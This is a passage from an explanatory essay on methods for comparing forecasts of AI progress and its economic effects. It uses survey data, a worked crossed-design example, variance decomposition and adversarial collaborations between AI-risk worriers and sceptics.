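The result reverses when forecasts are chosen for their boldness. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had settled, and only the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true. The four misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. A prediction that comes true late counts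 as a miss, so expecting too much too soon counts against a forecaster, but the ledger leaves out people who expected too little and never made a prominent prediction.

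## Separating differences of method from genuine disagreement

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project published dates for advanced AI that are more than 20 years apart, but they were forecasting different events under different conditions. To find out how much two such groups really disagree, an analyst can remove the differences in method one at a time:

1. Match the event and its conditions. Write the two definitions side by side, including who decides whether the event has happened, and turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones.
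2. Match the framing, so that both groups give years for fixed probabilities or both give probabilities for fixed years.
3. Recompute both medians from the individual answers with one aggregation rule.
4. Compare the people the organisers asked with the people who answered, and reweight the answers if some kinds of people are over-represented.
5. Put both questions to both panels.
6. See what gap remains, and look for its source.

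Steps 1 to 4 need only existing data, provided the organisers have released individual answers. Step 5 needs a new survey.

### What existing answers can show

Comparing definitions usually shows the direction of a gap but not its size. If event Y requires everything that event X requires and more, a consistent forecaster can't expect Y before X, but could expect it one year later or thirty. Conditions are easier to correct for, because that takes only simple arithmetic. The correction moved the LEAP experts' median from 2050 to about 2057, which widened the gap with the AI Futures Project.

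The framing of a question and the method of aggregating answers can each produce a gap between the forecasts of people who agree. AI Impacts' two framings gave medians about 17 years apart for the same milestone, and using the average of the Sentinel forecasts instead of the median changes the result by almost five years. If two groups used different framings and neither tried both, the analyst can only use a figure like AI Impacts' 17 years as a rough margin of error.

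The people who reply to a survey can also differ from those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 14% of the experts they invited to join LEAP had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who replied. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but 8% of the respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group on these and other characteristics, their main results barely changed.

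Reweighting can have little effect even when groups of experts give very different dates. If the experts with those ties gave dates 15 years earlier than everyone else, cutting their share from 28% to 14% would move the average date by only about two years. Reweighting also can't correct for anything the organisers didn't record, such as how strongly people felt about AI before they opened the invitation.

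### Putting both questions to both panels

Suppose panel A has published a median of 2030 for question X, and panel B has published 2045 for question Y. The gap is 15 years. The organisers then ask each panel the other question and get these invented results:

| | Question X | Question Y | Effect of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 2030 | 2041 | 11 years |
| Panel B | 2033 | 2045 | 12 years |
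| Effect of the panel | 3 years | 4 years | |

There are two ways to get from 2030 to 2045. Changing the question first adds 11 years, and then changing the panel adds 4. Changing the panel first adds 3 years, and then changing the question adds 12. Neither order is more correct, so the analyst averages them:

question's part = ½ × (11 + 12) = 11.5 years

panel's part = ½ × (3 + 4) = 3.5 years

About three quarters of the published gap therefore comes from differences in the question. The other 3.5 years is an upper estimate of genuine disagreement, because some of it may come from who replied.

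The split works well here because the question has almost the same effect on both panels. Suppose panel A had instead answered 2032 on question Y. The question would then add 2 years for panel A and 12 for panel B, and averaging as before would attribute 7 years to the question and 8 to the panel. Those averages hide the fact that the panels nearly agree about X but are 13 years apart on Y. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it means the panels disagree about the effect of the question itself. In AI forecasting, it could easily be the most important result, since people disagree about how quickly automated researchers would improve AI.

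Small panels also make the split imprecise. Suppose 25 people answer each question in each panel, nobody answers both, and individual dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. Each median then has a standard error of about 3.8 years, and so does each part of the split. The 11.5 years attributed to the question would still stand out clearly, but the 3.5 years attributed to the panel could be due to chance. Cutting the standard error to half of the panel estimate would take about 115 people per question in each panel, or 460 in all. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from six colleagues, who aren't a random sample of any group.

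Organisers could recruit fewer people by asking everyone both questions, because each person's general optimism cancels out and the question's effect can be measured more precisely. But people who have just written 2030 for X may anchor on it and choose a date for Y that is too close, or they may exaggerate the difference to show that they noticed it. Organisers can test for this by randomising the order and checking whether people give different dates for Y when they see it first. If they do, only the first answers are safe to use, and the organisers need 460 people after all.

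The surveys described so far fill in only parts of such a table. AI Impacts asked one panel two questions, and LEAP has asked experts, superforecasters and the public identical questions. Because the two projects asked about different milestones, their results can't be combined into one crossed design.

### A precedent in energy

Energy researchers have separated some of these effects by pooling individual answers from old surveys. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) collected 19 elicitations in which 215 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Three of the studies didn't specify the policy conditions behind their estimates, so the analysis used the other 16.

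They wanted to explain how wide each expert's range was relative to the expert's median:

*U* = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 50th percentile

An expert who gives $80, $100 and $130 has a *U* of 0.5. Their model, slightly simplified, is

ln *U* = *α* + *βS* + *γT* + *δE* + *θR* + *v* + *ε*

*S* is 1 for an in-person interview and 0 for a questionnaire by mail or online. *T* is the technology, *E* is the expert's employer and region, and *R* is the level of public research funding the expert was told to assume. *v* accounts for some experts giving wider ranges than others whatever the conditions, and *ε* is the remaining error. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient of 0.286 for interviews means that ranges were *e*^0.286 = 1.33 times as wide in interviews as in questionnaires.

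| Characteristic | Compared with | Change in relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed in person | Mail or online | +33% |
| Works in academia | Private sector | +12% |
| Works in the public sector | Private sector | About +7%, could be chance |
| Based in the EU | US | −12% |
| Nuclear, biofuels or biomass electricity | Solar | +17% to +19% |
| Carbon capture | Solar | +63% |
| Medium or high research funding | Low | No clear effect |

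How the organisers asked therefore made more difference than the expert's employer or region. Interviews widened the ranges mostly at the low-cost end, by getting experts to imagine better outcomes. Wider ranges counter experts' usual overconfidence, but only partly. In the earlier example, where 90% ranges contained the truth only 55% of the time, making them 33% wider would raise coverage to about 68%.

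The experts were not randomly assigned to interviews or questionnaires. Nemet and colleagues point out that people willing to sit through an interview may already have been considering more possibilities, and they recommend an experiment. Their standard errors account for repeated answers from the same expert, but not for what experts in the same study had in common, such as a briefing. With only 16 studies, the 33% is probably less certain than it looks. The regional difference also came mostly from biofuels. The model explains about 23% of the variation in the logarithm of *U*, so most of the differences between experts' ranges come from factors it doesn't include.

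An analyst could fit the same kind of model to AI forecasts, with terms for the milestone, the framing and the panel. But the model can separate two effects only if they occur in different combinations. If every academic had been interviewed and every industry expert had answered online, no regression could have separated the effect of the interview from the effect of the employer. Most groups that forecast AI use a definition nobody else uses, so the effect of the definition is similarly hard to separate from the effect of the group.

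### Uncertainty within people and between them

Researchers often report how much of the variation in a panel's forecasts is each person's own uncertainty and how much is disagreement between people. The formula is the *law of total variance*. If *T* is the forecast quantity and *i* is a panelist picked at random, then

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *i*)] + Var(E[*T* | *i*])

The first term is the average variance of the panelists' own curves, and the second is the variance of the means of those curves. Suppose one panelist's curve has a mean of 2035 and another's has a mean of 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The first term is 10² = 100. Each mean is 10 years from their average of 2045, so the second term is also 100, and each term accounts for half of the total variance.

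That is roughly what LEAP found. Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. The split varied by question. For the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI, individual uncertainty fell from 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, individual uncertainty rose from 41% in forecasts for 2030 to 48% in forecasts for 2040.

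The experts gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so Murphy and colleagues had to fit a curve to get the rest. The choice of curve matters because variance depends heavily on the extremes. In the example above, each forecaster's upper and lower quartiles are 13.5 years apart on a bell curve. A curve with the same quartiles but fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) has a standard deviation of 15 years, which would raise individual uncertainty from 50% of the variation to 70%. LEAP's raw answers, which don't depend on a fitted curve, suggest a rough balance between individual uncertainty and disagreement. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own middle half ran from 9% to 28%.

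Neither the 51% nor the rest isolates the effect of method, so it would be a mistake to read the 51% as genuine disagreement and the rest as noise. If a change in wording moves everyone's curve 12 years later, the two forecasters are centred on 2047 and 2067 instead of 2035 and 2055, but the split is still half and half. The formula can't detect a difference in method that affects everybody equally.

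Differences in method can also affect either the disagreement between panelists or their individual uncertainty. If some panelists misread a question, their answers count as disagreement. Murphy and colleagues dropped one question, on the use of AI in schools, because so many people had misinterpreted it. The way people answer affects individual uncertainty. If interviews made everyone's range 33% wider, individual uncertainty in the example would rise from 50% to 64% of the total, although nobody's central forecast had changed.

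### Conditional forecasts

Once the methods match, conditional forecasts can help locate the remaining disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used them to study the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth overall and in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

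The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in the economists' forecasts of average growth for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
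| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Almost all the disagreement was about how AI would affect the economy rather than how capable it would become. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. But they expected that scenario to add only about one percentage point to yearly growth, so a 13-point difference in its probability would change a growth forecast by only 0.13 points.

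So the 0.3% figure applies to forecasts of growth before 2030 by people who expect modest effects. The probability of rapid progress would matter far more to someone who thinks it would add ten percentage points to growth. The figure also doesn't apply to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, because those are forecasts of the speed of progress itself.

The analysis understates disagreement about AI because Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only overall and in the rapid scenario, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. The economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%. In the table, this counts as disagreement about the economy. Their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so moving this disagreement to the right row would probably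 shift one or two of the 16.1 points. The conclusion still holds, but the 0.3% is too low.

The groups also differed more on conditional questions. For 2045–2049, the economists' median growth forecast was 2.5% and the AI specialists' was 3%. In the rapid scenario the medians were 3.5% and 5.3%, so the gap grew from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The overall forecasts may have looked alike partly because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues suggest could have anchored respondents. If so, the shared survey format made the groups' views look closer than they were.

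For milestone dates, an organiser could ask both panels how long after event X they would expect event Y if X happened in 2030. In the version of the invented example with a large interaction, panel A would presumably say about two years and panel B about twelve. Those answers would show that the panels disagree about the step from X to Y and hardly at all about X.

### Bringing opposed forecasters together

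The people who disagree can also look for the source of their disagreement themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together on questions that might settle their dispute. The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament had barely changed either side's views.

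The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group's estimates moved much towards the other's.

They did learn something about where they differed. When the organisers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights how seriously some sceptics take the very long run. This suggests much of the dispute is about timing, though the longer question also covered more outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing short of extinction. Because both the deadline and the event changed,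 the comparison doesn't show how much of the convergence came from the extra time. Asking about the narrow event over a thousand years and the broad one by 2100 would have separated the two effects.

Participants in this kind of exercise often fail to change their opponents' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars from various collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

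### Near-term questions that divide the sides

The participants in the 2023 exercise also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100.

A forecasting question can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers. Suppose people who expect advanced AI soon give some result an 80% chance by the end of 2027, and people who expect it late give it 30%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first group by a factor of 2.7, and an observer who started out undecided would give that group a 73% chance of being right. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second group by a factor of 3.5, and the observer would give the first group a 22% chance. If the two forecasts were 60% and 55%, neither outcome would change the observer's view much. LEAP's question about AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 has this weakness, because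 all the groups gave similar forecasts.

The answer must also bear on the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, an invented forecaster who sees a 3% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her 3% would stay the same whether or not such an attack happened, so the cyberattack question is worthless for this purpose.

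Questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups were hard to find. One of the best was expected to close the gap by about one percentage point out of 20. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) accordingly presents the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. The small effect suggests that most of the dispute was about what happens after 2030, so results from the next few years are unlikely to settle it.

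People may also be poor judges of what they disagree about, and there is some evidence that language models are. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which questions their forecasts would depend on, then compared pairs of finished forecasts to see where they differed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled ones. This may not hold for people, but the comparison would be easy to try on them. LEAP's experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words explaining their forecasts in its first three rounds, and an analyst could compare the reasons given by early and late forecasters without asking either group to explain the difference.

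### When the definition is part of the dispute

A definition can be part of what people disagree about, although this procedure treats it as a matter of method that an analyst can change without affecting anyone's beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts, their ideas about cause and effect, and their concepts of intelligence and control. Moral differences mattered less. If people have different concepts of intelligence, choosing a definition of artificial general intelligence settles part of their argument before anyone gives a date.

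Suppose an organiser defines an AI milestone as passing a list of tests. Two forecasters might both answer 2031, even if one thinks a system that passes them could do almost any job and the other thinks it would merely be good at tests. They agree only about when a system will pass the tests. The RAND panel's agreement about machines that could pass IQ tests was of the same kind.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their scenarios, each of which combined research, coding, robotics and other abilities. Two economists could both assume "rapid" progress but picture different AI systems, and their disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress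 in robotics. This is a reasonable reason to doubt that everyone imagined something different, but it doesn't rule out differences over how far AI would go beyond the minimum for the rapid scenario, which the researchers also mention as a possible source of noise.

The 11.5 years attributed to the question in the crossed design may therefore include some genuine disagreement. An organiser can check by asking each panel why it prefers its own definition and what a system that met the other panel's definition would still be unable to do. If panel A says such a system could soon do everything and panel B lists ten occupations it still couldn't do, they disagree about AI, even if they give the same date for every milestone the organiser has defined.
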